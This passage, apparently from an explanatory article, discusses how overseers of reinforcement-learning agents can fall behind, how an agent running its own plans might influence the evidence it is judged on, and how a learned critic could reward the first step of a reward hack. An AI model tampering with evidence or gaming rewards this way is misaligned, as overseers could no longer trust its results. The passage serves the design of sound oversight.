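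An overseer that relies on old results may fall behind, as one did in the experiments by Lin and colleagues when it received no new results during training. Fresh results were safe there because the agent only proposed changes and the researchers ran the tests. An agent that carries out its own plans may be able to influence the evidence. Giving the overseer more results before training is a possible compromise, since this worked almost as well as regular updates in the same experiments.

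The amount of detail in a correction also matters. Subtracting 15 points from all confident plans uses a single number, which a person can inspect and question. A developer could instead train a large network on the agent's recorded results to correct the score of every possible step. Such a network would closely resemble a critic, the part of many ordinary reinforcement learning systems that learns from past episodes to predict later rewards. If it became accurate enough, it would give the first step of a hack a high score, because hacks usually earn high reward. A developer who keeps corrections few and simple can at least ask whether each one makes sense. For example, if a rule gave loan summaries extra points for a warmer tone, someone should check which applicants were getting the warm summaries.
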